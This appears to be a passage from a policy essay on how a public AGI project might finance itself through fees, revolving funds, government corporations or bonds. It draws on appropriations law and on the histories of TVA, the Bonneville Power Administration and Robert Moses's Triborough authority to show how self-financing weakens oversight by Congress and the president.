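The Commerce Department has a small fund of this kind for selling economic data. Its three-sentence statute provides $1,677,000 to start the fund, lets the department sell "economic and statistical data products", and allows it to use the fees "without further appropriation". The statute could cover access to AI models if Congress changed a few words.

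The Commerce Department may charge only what it needs to recover the full costs of producing the data, a limit that would need more thought for an AGI project. A developer that earns $20 billion from a model that cost $10 billion may still need $10 billion from outside to train a $30 billion successor. If the law let it collect only the first model's cost, it would need $20 billion from outside.

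Congress has also limited surpluses more directly. In the 1990s it let several departments set up funds that sell services such as payroll and accounting to other agencies. Most of these funds could cover their costs, hold a reasonable operating reserve, and keep up to 4% of yearly income for equipment and improvements. The rest went to the Treasury. A fund with $1 billion in yearly income could therefore keep at most $40 million for equipment and improvements, which would not buy many AI chips.

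The money must also serve the fund's legal purposes. In 1960 the Veterans Administration wanted to use its supply fund to recover silver from X-ray chemicals. GAO thought this was a good idea but not a supply operation, so the agency had to ask Congress to change the law, and Congress did. In 1988 GAO decided that the fund of Federal Prison Industries, a government company that employs prisoners, couldn't pay for a prison camp, because Congress had provided separate money for building prisons. An AI project with a fund for "selling access to models" might have trouble using it to build a power station.

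Much of a department's money expires on September 30, so a department with some left over might be tempted to pay an AI project in advance and decide later what to buy. The Defense Department did something similar when it sent money for laser printers to a fund at the Interior Department. The fund signed the contract 17 months later, 11 months after the money had expired. GAO found this improper because money from another agency keeps its original time limit until the fund has earned it. But this and similar cases were discovered only afterward, and an AI project with forty government customers would create many more chances to do the same.

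### Why kept receipts still count as an appropriation

GAO considers a law that lets an agency keep and spend its receipts, including sales income, a permanent appropriation, even if nobody votes on the money that year. It reasons that money received for the government belongs in the Treasury and that only an appropriation can take it out. A federal appeals court agreed in 1965, adding that a revolving fund might be unconstitutional if it weren't an appropriation. This fits the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on consumer finance funding, which requires only that a law identify a source of money and a purpose.

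Repaying its start-up money does not give an agency ownership of its income. Federal Prison Industries repaid its original funding in the 1930s and has funded itself from sales since, but GAO still treats its fund as an appropriation.

Unless Congress makes an exception, the rules on appropriated money cover everything the fund pays for. GAO has applied them to entertainment, phones in private homes and the salaries of employees who aren't US citizens. The rules on non-citizens' salaries could matter a great deal to a project that wanted to recruit the best AI researchers, many of whom come from abroad.

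The label also means that Congress has consented once, by passing the law, and can withdraw or narrow that consent. GAO points out that Congress can limit how much an agency spends in any given year, even when the agency has permanent authority.

Congress once made the Panama Canal's operator depend on appropriations, even though the canal earned plenty of income. A government corporation ran the canal until 1979. Then, according to GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), Congress replaced it with a commission that needed appropriations, because Congress wanted closer oversight during the last years of US control. Congress gave the commission a revolving fund in 1987 and turned the commission back into a corporation in 1996.

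But each of those changes required a new law, which the president could have vetoed. Congress's best option against a determined president would probably be to add a limit on the project's spending to one of the large annual funding bills. The president could then protect the project only by vetoing money for many other agencies.

### Government corporations

A president who wanted to give the project more freedom by turning it into a corporation would also need an act of Congress. *Title 31* of the U.S. Code forbids an agency to set up or buy a corporation to act for it unless a law specifically authorises this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* explains that, unlike the states, the federal government has no general law under which anyone can form a company, so each federal corporation needs its own charter.

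Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945, after a two-year Senate study found no effective control over government corporations. The act was meant to make them answer to Congress while leaving them free enough to do business, according to GAO's *Government Corporations*. Each year, a wholly owned corporation must send the president a "business-type budget" with its expected income, costs and borrowing. The president can change this budget before sending it to Congress. Under section 9104, Congress then considers the budget, appropriates any money needed, and makes the corporation's own resources available for operating and administrative expenses.

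Section 9104 does not prevent a corporation from financing its activities "as authorized under another law", so an AI corporation whose charter let it spend what it earned could keep doing so without a yearly vote, even if Congress disliked its budget. Congress would still get regular information, because an inspector general or outside auditor must check the accounts and report to committees of both chambers. A committee can also ask GAO for a separate audit. But Congress would have to pass a law to act on the findings.

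The miscellaneous receipts rule also still applies to government corporations. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions, may put its insurance income in revolving funds. But when it received payments for financial analysis, GAO decided in 2007 that the corporation had to give them to the Treasury because no law let it keep them. To keep its income, an AI corporation would need a charter that covered every kind it expected to earn.

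A corporation has the most freedom in deciding how to spend. Many charters let the corporation determine the "character and necessity" of its expenses, which allows it to ignore many general restrictions, including one on hiring publicity experts. In 1977 GAO had no legal objection when a corporation paid for storm windows at its chairman's house, travel for the chairman's spouse, and the chairman's membership in a private tennis club. These are small examples of how managers can capture a public body.

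Even a corporation whose charter frees it from other laws on public spending can face limits. In 1935 the Comptroller General ruled that one such corporation couldn't let its lawyers represent private clients who were dealing with it.

Congress can also give up the yearly budget review by leaving a corporation out of the 1945 act. GAO's 1983 report *Congress Should Consider Revising Basic Corporate Control Laws* found that the act did not cover 23 government corporations, about half of those that existed then. The budget rules also don't apply to mixed-ownership corporations, because Congress in 1945 thought of them as having private shareholders with an interest in the profits. If Congress set up an AI company with both public and private owners and listed it in this category, the company would not have to submit a yearly budget. Selling shares to investors could therefore weaken Congress's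 control even if the government kept most of them.

### Non-appropriated fund bodies and the Core Concepts case

Some federal bodies, known to lawyers as non-appropriated fund instrumentalities, run on money that the government doesn't treat as appropriated. The oldest are shops and clubs for soldiers, and the law describes the military ones as existing "for the comfort, pleasure, contentment, or physical or mental improvement" of the armed forces. The category is vague outside the military. GAO noted in 1977 that the category had no official definition, and some agencies insisted that their programmes were private associations.

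A self-financing project might want the label, because rules on appropriated money generally don't apply to bodies that have it. Whether a body qualifies depends a lot on who is asking and why, as the case of Federal Prison Industries shows. In 1997 the company hired Core Concepts, a furniture marketing firm, to help sell its products to federal agencies. Two years later it ended the contract, and the firm sued the United States for damages.

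Under the precedents of the time, the claims court could hear Core Concepts' contract case only if appropriated money could pay the judgment. The firm pointed to GAO's view that the Prison Industries fund was a continuing appropriation. In *Core Concepts of Florida, Incorporated v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit declined to follow that view in deciding whether the claims court could hear the case. It found that Congress had deliberately kept the fund separate from general federal revenue and that Prison Industries was a non-appropriated fund body, so the firm lost without a hearing on the merits.

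So GAO treated the fund as an appropriation, and the court did not. The court's ruling protected Prison Industries from the people it did business with, but it didn't free the company from Congress. The judges relied on a statute that specified where the company had to put its money and what it could spend it on, and Congress could amend that statute.

Funding itself no longer protects an agency from contract suits in the claims court. In *Slattery v. United States* (2011), shareholders of a failed bank sued over contracts that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had broken. The government argued that the claims court had no power to hear the case because fees from banks funded the corporation. The full Federal Circuit disagreed by six votes to four. It held that the claims court's power depends on whether a body acted on behalf of the government, whatever the source of its money, and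 told courts to stop relying on earlier decisions that conflicted with this.

A company that supplied chips to a self-financing AI project could therefore sue if the project broke its contract, unless Congress had clearly barred such suits. Taxpayers might have to pay, because a standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund covers many court awards against the government. Congress can instead make a body pay its own awards, as it does with the Postal Service. An AI project might sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its charter should probably specify who pays if it breaks them.

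### Where $1 billion of sales would go

Suppose the project sells $1 billion of model access in a year, and serving the customers costs $150 million. The table shows where the money goes under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Where the $1 billion goes | Who may spend it | How Congress can stop the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency with a general power to charge fees | The Treasury's general fund | Nobody, until Congress appropriates it | Do nothing |
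| Fees that need a later appropriation | An account reserved for the project | The project, up to the amount in the yearly law | Leave the amount out of the next law |
| Revolving fund | The fund, inside the Treasury | The project, for the fund's legal purposes | Pass a law that limits or ends the fund |
| Wholly owned corporation that may keep its receipts | Its own account, normally at the Treasury | Its managers, with wide discretion | Pass a law, after seeing a budget each year |
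| Mixed-ownership corporation that may keep its receipts | Its own account, normally at the Treasury | Its managers, with wide discretion | Pass a law, with no yearly budget to review |
| Non-appropriated fund body | Its own separate account | Its managers, under its statute or its department's rules | Pass a law |

The ordinary agency ends up $150 million worse off. If a yearly law releases $600 million of the fees, the project has $450 million for research after serving its customers, and the other $400 million stays in the account. With a revolving fund, the project has $850 million for research if the statute lists research among the fund's purposes and doesn't cap the surplus. The corporations also have $850 million, with fewer rules on spending it.

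Moving an agency from yearly releases of its earnings to a revolving fund changes the politics far more than the accounting. Under yearly releases, the agency can spend what it earns only if Congress votes to allow it each year. A revolving fund gives the agency standing authority to spend the money, and the president can veto a bill that would take that authority away.

No agency could lawfully become self-financing without a statute. The nearest thing to an exception is the army's post exchanges, shops for soldiers that the War Department set up by its own order in the late nineteenth century. But the exchanges bought their stock with soldiers' company funds rather than public money. An AI project could not start that way, because it would need billions of dollars' worth of chips.

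The statute might already exist, though, because some laws are very broad. The fund of the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells federal hydroelectric power, takes in receipts "from all sources". A president might place an AI project inside a body with similar powers and argue that selling access to models was part of its mission. Given the rulings on silver and prison camps, GAO would probably object, but the project could be earning money long before anyone settled the dispute.

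Congress might also consent without much debate. In 1992 it used a spending bill that covered three departments to create a revolving fund for the National Technical Information Service, which distributes government research reports. An AI project would need only a similar paragraph in one bill.

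## The Tennessee Valley Authority and Bonneville, federal agencies funded by their customers

Two federal power agencies already fund themselves with customer payments. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) generates electricity for about 10 million people in Tennessee and parts of six nearby states. The Bonneville Power Administration sells power from federal dams in the Columbia River basin and owns most of the high-voltage lines in the Pacific Northwest. Both need a great deal of capital, as an AGI project would. TVA borrows from private investors, and Bonneville borrows from the Treasury.

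### Why TVA asked for its own bonds

Congress created TVA in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and develop a poor region, and at first funded it entirely through appropriations. By 1944 TVA had run out of good places for dams, while demand for power kept growing, so it turned to coal. TVA's *The Great Compromise* says Congress appropriated more than $1 billion between 1950 and 1954, almost all of it for coal-fired plants.

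Coal plants were harder to defend in Congress than dams, because dams also prevent floods, while coal plants only do what private power companies already do. In 1948 a Republican Congress refused to pay for a plant at New Johnsonville, Tennessee, and TVA got the money only after the Democrats won that autumn's elections. When the Republicans returned to power in 1953, they refused to fund another plant near Memphis. President Eisenhower's administration instead backed a plan for two private utilities to supply the city, but a conflict of interest ended it.

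TVA could not plan for growing demand if each election might decide whether it could build the next plant. In 1955 its board asked Congress for permission to sell bonds and repay them from electricity sales. Some of TVA's supporters were nervous about giving up appropriations, but Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee thought the alternative might be no expansion at all. Eisenhower, who had told friends he would like to sell the whole agency, also supported the idea. Self-financing offered TVA's supporters a steady source of money and its opponents an end to spending taxes on the agency.

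Private power companies in the neighbouring states still objected, because they expected TVA to use its new freedom to sell cheap power to their customers. The chairman of the House Rules Committee kept the bill from reaching a vote until 1959, when the companies got an amendment confining TVA to the area it already served.

### What Congress demanded in 1959

Under *Public Law 86-137* (1959), TVA and its local distributors may sell power only where they were the main supplier on July 1, 1957, and in a narrow strip around that area. This limit, which people in the region call "the fence", keeps TVA from expanding. It also came to protect TVA, because customers inside the fence can't easily leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Privatizing the Tennessee Valley Authority* explains that another law limits rivals' ability to use TVA's transmission lines to reach them.

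Congress also required TVA to repay $1 billion of past appropriations, at $10 million a year at first and later $20 million, and to pay the Treasury interest on the balance. At that pace, repayment took until 2014. TVA could postpone payments for up to two years in a drought or a business slump.

The Act's "rate test" requires TVA to charge enough to cover its running costs, its payments to state and local governments, its debt service and its payments to the Treasury. The board may add a margin for new investment, but it must consider the goal of selling power "at rates as low as are feasible". A second test protects lenders from managers who might let the power plants decay. In every five-year period, TVA must put at least as much money into new power assets or debt reduction as its existing assets lose in value through wear and age.

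TVA's bonds are not debts of the United States, and lenders have a claim only on what TVA earns from power. In exchange, Congress exempted TVA from the requirements of other laws when it sells bonds and builds plants with the proceeds. Congress also exempted TVA's power funds from apportionment, the process by which the White House budget office releases money to agencies in instalments.

The 1959 bargain initially barred TVA, with narrow exceptions, from using bond proceeds or power revenues to start a new power project until its construction programme had been before Congress for 90 days. During that time, the two chambers could change the programme by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Eisenhower objected to being bypassed, and Congress removed the provision after eight days, on August 14.

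That provision would have let ordinary majorities in Congress stop a new plant, but without it Congress needs a new law, which the president can veto. The Supreme Court ruled out this kind of congressional veto in 1983, so Congress could not copy the provision into a law for an AGI project. It could instead forbid the project to start any data centre above a certain size until both chambers had passed a law approving it. Either chamber could then block the data centre by not passing that law.

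### A ceiling fixed in dollars

The 1959 Act capped TVA's outstanding bonds at $750 million. *Title 16* of the U.S. Code, in its notes on the TVA Act, lists the increases: to $1.75 billion in 1966, $5 billion in 1970, $15 billion in 1975 and $30 billion in 1979. Congress raised the cap fortyfold in twenty years and has not changed it in the 47 years since.

An agency that stays the same size can stay under a ceiling on outstanding bonds indefinitely, because every bond it repays makes room for a new one. A growing agency eventually reaches the ceiling and has to ask Congress to raise it. Its opponents then have the same advantage they would have under annual funding, because they win if Congress does nothing. Congress gave up its yearly vote on TVA's power business in 1959 but kept an occasional vote on its growth.

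Inflation reduces the real value of TVA's $30 billion debt ceiling, set in 1979, and so brings closer the vote in Congress needed to raise it. TVA's internal watchdog calculated in *History, Status, and Alternatives* (2011) that $30 billion in 1979 equaled more than $90 billion in 2010 dollars. By 2026 the ceiling had lost more than three-quarters of its value.

TVA had record revenue of $14.2 billion in the year to September 2026, up 4%, according to EconoTimes' *TVA Posts 56% Net Income Gain as Fiscal 2026 Revenue Climbs 4%* (2026). It ended that year with about $24 billion of debt, roughly $6 billion below its debt ceiling. TVA expects to spend $4.2 billion on capital projects in the next year. If it borrowed that much each year, it would reach the ceiling in less than 18 months, but it normally pays for part of its investment from revenue.

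TVA's executives were already lobbying Congress for a higher debt limit in October 2026 (Dassow 2026, *TVA meeting with members of Congress about raising $30B debt ceiling*). Data centres have increased demand for electricity, and TVA wants to build nuclear plants. Its finance chief, Tom Rice, argued that bonds would cost customers less than borrowing through outside partners.

Others saw an opportunity to set conditions. The campaign group Appalachian Voices accepted in *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* (2026) that the $30 billion ceiling was too low, but wanted Congress to make TVA open its board's committee meetings to the public before raising it. Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy pointed out in *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit* that TVA had ended the year with $1 billion less debt than projected. She saw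 no reason to rush an increase through before the new Congress arrived. The ceiling was working as it is supposed to, because TVA wanted something from Congress and this gave people with complaints about TVA a chance to be heard.

A ceiling would constrain a growing AGI project much sooner. Suppose the project borrows $5 billion in its first year and triples its borrowing each year after that. It would owe $20 billion after two years and would pass $30 billion early in the third. It would exceed even a $60 billion ceiling before the end of that year, when its debt would be $65 billion.

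TVA's management has suggested replacing the dollar ceiling with a financial ratio, perhaps one that compares its cash flow with the payments it owes. This would suit a power company, because it ties borrowing to what the company can afford. But an AGI project whose revenue tripled could borrow about three times as much without asking anyone. The ratio can also be erratic. TVA's doubled from 1.07 to 2.15 between 2009 and 2010, mainly because fewer of its bonds came due, while its total debt hardly changed.

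### Borrowing that the ceiling doesn't count

TVA has also raised money in ways that don't count towards the ceiling. Between 2000 and 2003 it leased 24 new gas turbines to private investors for 50 years and immediately leased them back for 20. The investors paid about $945 million upfront, and TVA owed them rent twice a year. TVA did the same with some equipment and software for another $389 million. It also gave local power companies a discount for paying for electricity in advance.

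The White House budget office concluded that the leases were equivalent to buying the turbines with borrowed money. TVA's lawyers replied that the ceiling covers only "bonds, notes, and other evidences of indebtedness", and that Congress knew the difference between a bond and a lease. GAO found the law unclear and TVA's reading "not unreasonable", even though the leases affected TVA's finances as debt would. In 2004 the budget office drafted a bill to count such obligations toward the ceiling, but Congress never passed it. By September 2010 TVA had $2.2 billion of these obligations, on top of $23.4 billion of ordinary debt.

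These leases put the investors ahead of bondholders, because TVA treats the rent as an operating cost, which it pays before its bonds. An agency that uses such leases to get around its borrowing limit can therefore make its bonds a little riskier.

The gap would be far wider for an AI developer. Nearly all of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of future commitments are contracts for compute and infrastructure, and few of them would count as bonds. If Congress copied TVA's ceiling into a law for an AGI project, the project could commit to hundreds of billions of dollars in rent without coming near the ceiling. A useful ceiling would have to count every long-term payment the project couldn't cancel.

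### How TVA overbuilt

Congress doubled TVA's borrowing ceiling to $30 billion in 1979, mainly so the agency could build nuclear plants. Demand then grew more slowly than TVA expected, and it abandoned many of the reactors. Others ran late and over budget, and TVA shut down its operating reactors in 1985 over safety concerns. Its debt and similar obligations peaked at more than $27 billion in 1996.

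TVA earned nothing from the unfinished reactors, but it still owed the money it had borrowed to build them. It also left its basic rates unchanged for ten years, which pleased customers but delayed paying down the debt. The inspector general calculated that TVA's debt in 1994 was 9% larger than the value of its working assets. A 1997 plan to cut the debt in half within ten years failed because TVA spent much of the cash on running costs and new projects. By 2003, it had reduced its total obligations by only $975 million.

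A private company in this position might have gone bankrupt, or its shareholders might have replaced the managers. Lenders knew that TVA's customers had few alternatives and that its board could raise their rates, so its bonds were safe and it could more easily finance bad projects. The Congressional Research Service notes that no outside regulator has to approve those rates.

The ceiling did little to prevent any of this. Congress approved a total and let TVA decide what to build with it, using TVA's own forecasts of demand. An AGI project would also base its requests for money on forecasts, which Congress would find even harder to check. Congress could approve borrowing in smaller amounts, each tied to a particular data centre or training run, but this would bring back many of the delays that TVA wanted to escape in 1955.

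### Bonneville's fund at the Treasury

Congress created Bonneville in 1937 to sell power from federal dams. It has always been part of a government department, which since 1977 has been the Department of Energy, and it has an administrator instead of a board. Until the 1970s, Bonneville paid its receipts to the Treasury and depended on appropriations, much like the ordinary agency with $1 billion of AI sales in the previous section.

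The Federal Columbia River Transmission System Act of 1974 changed that by creating a revolving fund, the Bonneville Power Administration Fund, for everything Bonneville earns. The spending still has to appear in the annual budget the president sends to Congress, and Congress can direct or limit it in an appropriations law. A member who dislikes a Bonneville project can therefore seek a restriction in the annual appropriations bill, but the spending continues if the bill doesn't mention it.

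Bonneville borrows by selling bonds to the Treasury. The Treasury charges roughly the interest that private investors would ask of a government corporation, so the interest rate includes little subsidy. But Bonneville does not have to persuade investors to buy its bonds or rely on a market for them in a crisis.

The 1974 Act limited this borrowing to $1.25 billion. Congress has since raised the limit several times, including to $7.7 billion in the 2009 economic stimulus act and to $17.7 billion in the 2021 infrastructure act, which made part of the increase unavailable until the 2028 budget year. TVA's ceiling stayed the same over this period. Bonneville's case shows that a dollar limit doesn't guarantee a real debate about raising it. The $10 billion increase in 2021 was a small item in a law that authorised about $1.2 trillion of spending, and few members would have voted against funding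 for roads and bridges because of it.

Bonneville has less freedom than TVA to set prices. It proposes rates after formal hearings in which its customers can challenge the evidence, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must then approve them. Customers can also challenge the rates in a federal appeals court. But the commission mainly checks that the rates are high enough to cover Bonneville's costs and repay the government for the dams. It doesn't decide whether Bonneville needed to spend the money, so its review doesn't protect customers from paying for Bonneville's mistakes.

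### The nuclear plants that Bonneville's customers paid for

In the late 1960s, planners in the Northwest expected demand for electricity to exceed what the dams could supply. Bonneville had no authority to build nuclear plants, so the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of local public utilities, would borrow the money and build them, and Bonneville would guarantee the payments through a scheme called net billing.

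Suppose a town's utility owed Bonneville $10 million a year for power, and its share of a nuclear plant's costs was $3 million. The utility paid $3 million to the Supply System, and Bonneville took $3 million off its power bill. The utility still paid $10 million in total, but Bonneville was $3 million short and had to raise everyone's rates to make up for it, even if the plant never produced any power.

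Bonneville backed three plants in this way, except for the share of the third that private utilities owned. It couldn't back any more because the credits couldn't exceed what the utilities owed it. A change in tax rules had also made the method less attractive. In 1976 it warned the utilities that it might not be able to meet their growing needs after 1983. Under this pressure, 88 of them agreed to pay for two more plants themselves, whether or not the plants were ever finished.

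The Supply System had little experience with projects so large, and it was trying to build five reactors at once. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion by 1981. Demand also fell short of forecasts, partly because higher prices led people to use less power. In January 1982 the Supply System cancelled plants 4 and 5.

The utilities still owed the money for those two plants, but in June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's cities and utility districts had lacked the legal power to sign such contracts. Without their payments, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. It was then the largest municipal default in US history, and the bondholders recovered only part of what they had lent.

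The lenders to the first three plants got paid because Bonneville backed the debt. Only plant 2 was finished, and it has run since 1984. Bonneville's customers also paid for plants 1 and 3, which never produced power, and were still paying decades later. Bonneville's wholesale rates rose severalfold between 1979 and 1984, largely because of the nuclear debts.

None of this debt counted against Bonneville's borrowing limit, because the Supply System had issued the bonds. An AGI project could easily do something similar by promising to rent a private developer's data centre for fifteen years, whether or not it needed the chips. The developer could use that promise to borrow $50 billion, and the project's own accounts would show no bonds. If demand for the models then fell, the project would have to raise its prices, and its customers could leave more easily than a town in Washington state could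 in 1983.

In 1981 Washington state voters passed an initiative that required a public vote before the Supply System could issue more bonds for its plants. A federal appeals court struck it down because it broke the state's obligations to people who had already bought bonds.

### Presidents and the two agencies

Franklin Roosevelt dismissed TVA's first chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938 after a long feud among the directors, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal two years later. TVA still depended on appropriations then, but becoming self-financing did little to weaken the president's power to dismiss directors. In August 2020 President Trump dismissed two directors, including the chairman, over a plan to give technology jobs to contractors who employed foreign workers. TVA dropped the plan within days, though it needed no money from the president or Congress to carry it out.

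Trump went further in 2025. He dismissed the director Michelle Moore in late March and the chairman, Joe Ritch, on April 1, leaving four members on a board of nine that needs five for a quorum. He dismissed a third director, Beth Geer, in June. The remaining directors could keep existing operations going but could not start new programmes or change TVA's direction. In December the Senate confirmed four new directors nominated by Trump. They took office in January 2026, which restored the quorum.

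Lenders don't seem to have minded much. TVA's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission show that it sold three large bond issues in the year to September 2025. The last two, worth $2.75 billion together, came after the board lost its quorum. Bondholders care whether customers will pay their electricity bills, so they had little reason to defend the directors' independence. An AGI project's lenders might be just as calm if a president dismissed a director for refusing to release a dangerous model.

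The new board soon made decisions that fitted the president's policies. In February 2026 it voted to keep the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants open, reversing the old board's plans to retire them. Rising demand from data centres gave it an economic reason to do so. By August it had also started charging data centres under a separate class of rates. In November the board voted to supply power to Korea Zinc (Dassow, 2026, *TVA board approves Korea Zinc power, Watts Bar application. See all votes*). The company plans a metal smelter in Tennessee with financial support from the administration. These decisions might all be good for the region, but the president's choice of directors is the most obvious reason for the reversal on the coal plants.

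TVA has also faced political pressure over executive pay. In 2020 Trump called the chief executive's pay of about $8 million ridiculous. Dassow (2026) reports in *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B* that by November 2026 pay for the job was the lowest it had ever been, even though revenue was the highest. An AGI project would compete with private companies for researchers, so similar pay limits could harm it more than they harm a power company.

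The debt ceiling gives the president another source of influence over TVA, because raising it takes a law, which the president can veto. Dassow notes that the talks with Congress came as Trump was speaking more favourably about TVA's direction. An agency that wants the president to sign a bill has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, even if it funds itself entirely.

Vacancies may again stop the board from acting. WIVK-FM's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) warned in November that the board could lose its quorum again. A president who doesn't fill seats on a public agency's board can leave the agency's managers in charge, with nobody above them authorized to change course. TVA's board went without a quorum for about nine months, long enough for a leading AI developer to release several new models.

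Bonneville was even more exposed because it sits inside a department. The administration's early 2025 orders to shrink the federal workforce covered Bonneville's staff of about 3,100. About 200 accepted offers to leave, and the agency withdrew roughly 90 job offers and dismissed more than 100 probationary employees. It soon asked about 30 of them to return because it needed them to run the grid, and court orders later forced the government to reinstate others. Utilities in the region protested, correctly, that the cuts saved taxpayers nothing because the utilities' own customers paid these salaries. But Bonneville's employees work for the executive branch, and the source of their pay does not change who can dismiss them.

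Self-financing keeps TVA's income fairly safe from the president, because the law and TVA's agreement with its bondholders reserve the money for the power business and payments to the Treasury. It doesn't protect TVA's decisions from the president. An AGI project with the same rules couldn't pay for a president's election campaign, but a president who controlled its board could decide what the models were for.

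### Planning for decades and paying for mistakes

Defenders of self-financing point out that a power plant takes years to build and can run for half a century, so yearly budgets suit it badly. TVA increased its generating capacity by about 55% between 1979 and 2010 without asking Congress to pay for any of it. TVA has also been a good deal for the Treasury. In 2011, TVA's management expected its total payments to the Treasury to exceed $3.6 billion by 2014.

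Supporters of this arrangement also think it fair for the people who use the electricity to pay for it. A taxpayer in Oregon doesn't have to support a coal plant in Tennessee, and customers who pay the full cost have a reason to waste less.

This argument is strongest when customers also pay for mistakes. In December 2008 a dike failed at TVA's Kingston plant and spilled more than a billion gallons of coal ash sludge into nearby rivers and onto nearby land. TVA's customers eventually paid more than $1 billion for the clean-up, but only after the sludge had destroyed people's homes. An AGI project's customers could not pay for every kind of harm its models might do, and most of the people harmed might not be customers.

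Critics mainly complain that nobody outside these agencies has enough reason or power to question a bad investment. TVA's history supports this complaint. Its board could set its own rates, its customers couldn't leave, and Congress paid most attention when TVA was near its borrowing ceiling. Appropriations would not necessarily have led to better choices, though, because Congress likes large construction projects and had supported TVA's nuclear programme. In 2013 the Obama administration went further than most critics and proposed considering whether to sell TVA, partly because its spending of borrowed money counts towards the federal deficit even though taxpayers don't guarantee the bonds. Local politicians from both parties objected, and TVA remained in public ownership.

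### What an AGI authority would inherit

If Congress followed the TVA model and let an AGI authority sell its own bonds, the authority would have to repay them sooner than TVA does. TVA can borrow for 30 years or more because its power plants last that long and its customers will still need electricity. AI chips last perhaps five years. At 4.5% interest, repaying $30 billion in equal yearly amounts costs about $1.8 billion a year over 30 years but $6.8 billion a year over five, nearly four times as much.

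A state AGI project would also have trouble promising to charge enough to cover its costs. TVA can make that promise because its customers can't buy from anyone else. An AI developer that raised its prices might bring in less money, since its customers could switch to a rival or to a free model. Investors would probably demand high interest, a monopoly or a government guarantee. The guarantee would be the easiest for Congress to grant, but it would leave taxpayers to cover the kind of losses that TVA's bonds were supposed to spare them.

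Private AI companies would have good reason to demand a fence, as Georgia's power company did in 1959. Since people can use AGI anywhere, the companies would probably try to limit the authority's customers rather than its territory, perhaps to government departments and universities. Most of its income would then come from money that Congress had appropriated to someone else. TVA accepted a fence because it already had enough customers inside it, but an AGI authority that accepted one at the start might never earn enough to fund itself.

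The Bonneville model would avoid some of these problems. The Treasury can lend to a project that private investors would refuse, and a revolving fund needs no captive customers until the loans come due. But the authority would depend on a department whose head answers to the president, and taxpayers would lose money if the authority couldn't repay its loans. The limit on its Treasury loans would need to include any private partners' debts the authority promised to support, or it could repeat the Supply System's mistake on a much larger scale.

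Congress could more easily shrink or close an AGI project funded like Bonneville than one funded like TVA. The first would owe money only to the Treasury, and Congress could write off that debt. TVA's private bondholders have enforceable contracts, so Congress would have to deal with their claims before taking away the income that pays them.

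## Robert Moses and bonds that bound elected governments

Robert Moses shaped New York's bridges, roads and parks from 1934 to 1968 without ever being elected to office. Much of his independence came from the tolls on a single bridge. TVA's bonds freed it from asking Congress to pay for each new plant. Moses went further and used bonds to stop elected officials from changing the powers of the body that issued them.

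### A debt that never ran out

New York State created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge joining Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens. The bridge was to be "self-liquidating", which according to NYC Municipal Archives' *Triborough Bridge* meant that the tolls would end once they had covered its cost. The authority would close once it had repaid its bonds. Moses joined its three-member board in 1934 and was soon running it. The bridge opened in 1936 and earned far more than anyone expected, so Moses faced losing the authority within a few years.

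Robert Moses was used to writing the laws for his own agencies, according to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974). In the late 1930s he got the legislature to amend the law governing the Triborough Bridge Authority. In Caro's account, the crucial change was a single sentence that let the authority replace its bonds with new ones before it had paid off the old ones.

Suppose an authority owes $50 million on a bridge and, ignoring interest, repays $10 million a year from tolls. After five years it owes nothing and has to close. But suppose that after four years, when it still owes $10 million, it borrows $60 million. It uses $10 million to repay the old bonds and $50 million to build a second bridge. It now collects tolls on two bridges, has several more years of debt to repay, and can do the same thing again before it pays off that debt.

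The new bonds also protected the authority's powers. A bond covenant is a promise to lenders, enforceable as a contract, about how an issuer will run its business and use its income. Triborough pledged its tolls to its lenders, and its contract with them included the powers it needed to collect and spend those tolls. In section 563 of the Public Authorities Law (*Agreement of the state*, New York State Senate), the state also pledges to bondholders that it "will not limit or alter the rights hereby vested in the authority" to run its crossings and set its tolls until the bondholders are repaid. It also promises that nobody will build a competing road across the East River north of 73rd Street.

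A legislature can normally repeal any law it has passed, but repealing the law behind Moses's bonds would have broken a contract with the bondholders. Each new bond issue extended that contract further into the future.

Elected officials agreed to all this because it seemed to have no drawbacks for them. The historian Owen Gutfreund explains in Ballon and Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007) that toll authorities could build major works during the Depression with little or no public money up front. Their bonds needed no public vote and didn't count towards state or city debt limits. Moses had copied the idea from the Port Authority, which New York and New Jersey had set up in 1921.

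Lenders were more cautious than the politicians. They doubted that tolls on the Henry Hudson Bridge would repay the cost of two decks, so Moses built only one deck at first. When the tolls came in steadily, he borrowed the money for the second.

### What historians dispute about Moses

Caro argues that Moses began as an idealist, came to want power for its own sake, and did New York great harm with his highways and slum clearance. Moses replied in a furious 23-page statement, which Boeing (2021) reprints in *We Live in a Motorized Civilization*. He said Caro knew nothing about public authorities, which have to sell their bonds "on character, not on government guarantees against loss". He also pointed out that the city's Board of Estimate, which included the mayor, had consented to his projects there.

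Moses was right that his lenders had no general guarantee from taxpayers, but this helps explain why they wanted such strong promises from the state. If a borrower can't fall back on taxes, its lenders will care a great deal about who can cut its tolls.

Later historians have objected more to Caro's account of the city than to his account of the bonds. Kenneth Jackson, in Ballon and Jackson, says that Caro exaggerates Moses's influence and that Detroit, Los Angeles and other cities built highways just as eagerly without him. Partisan Review's *The Master Builder* (1975) had already disputed that Moses alone was responsible for what New York built. Much of the money also came from the federal government, which paid 90% of the cost of interstate highways after 1956 and set strict rules for their design. Caro has not changed his mind, and when people asked him decades later whether New York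 needed a new Robert Moses, he said no, according to History News Network's *Robert Caro*.

Gutfreund is much kinder to Moses than Caro is, but still agrees that Moses set up the authorities to escape normal oversight. Tolls let him pay for engineers and plans before anyone had approved a project, so when federal grants became available, he had plans ready and other cities often didn't. An AGI project could use a surplus in the same way, designing a data centre and finding a site before asking Congress to pay for construction.

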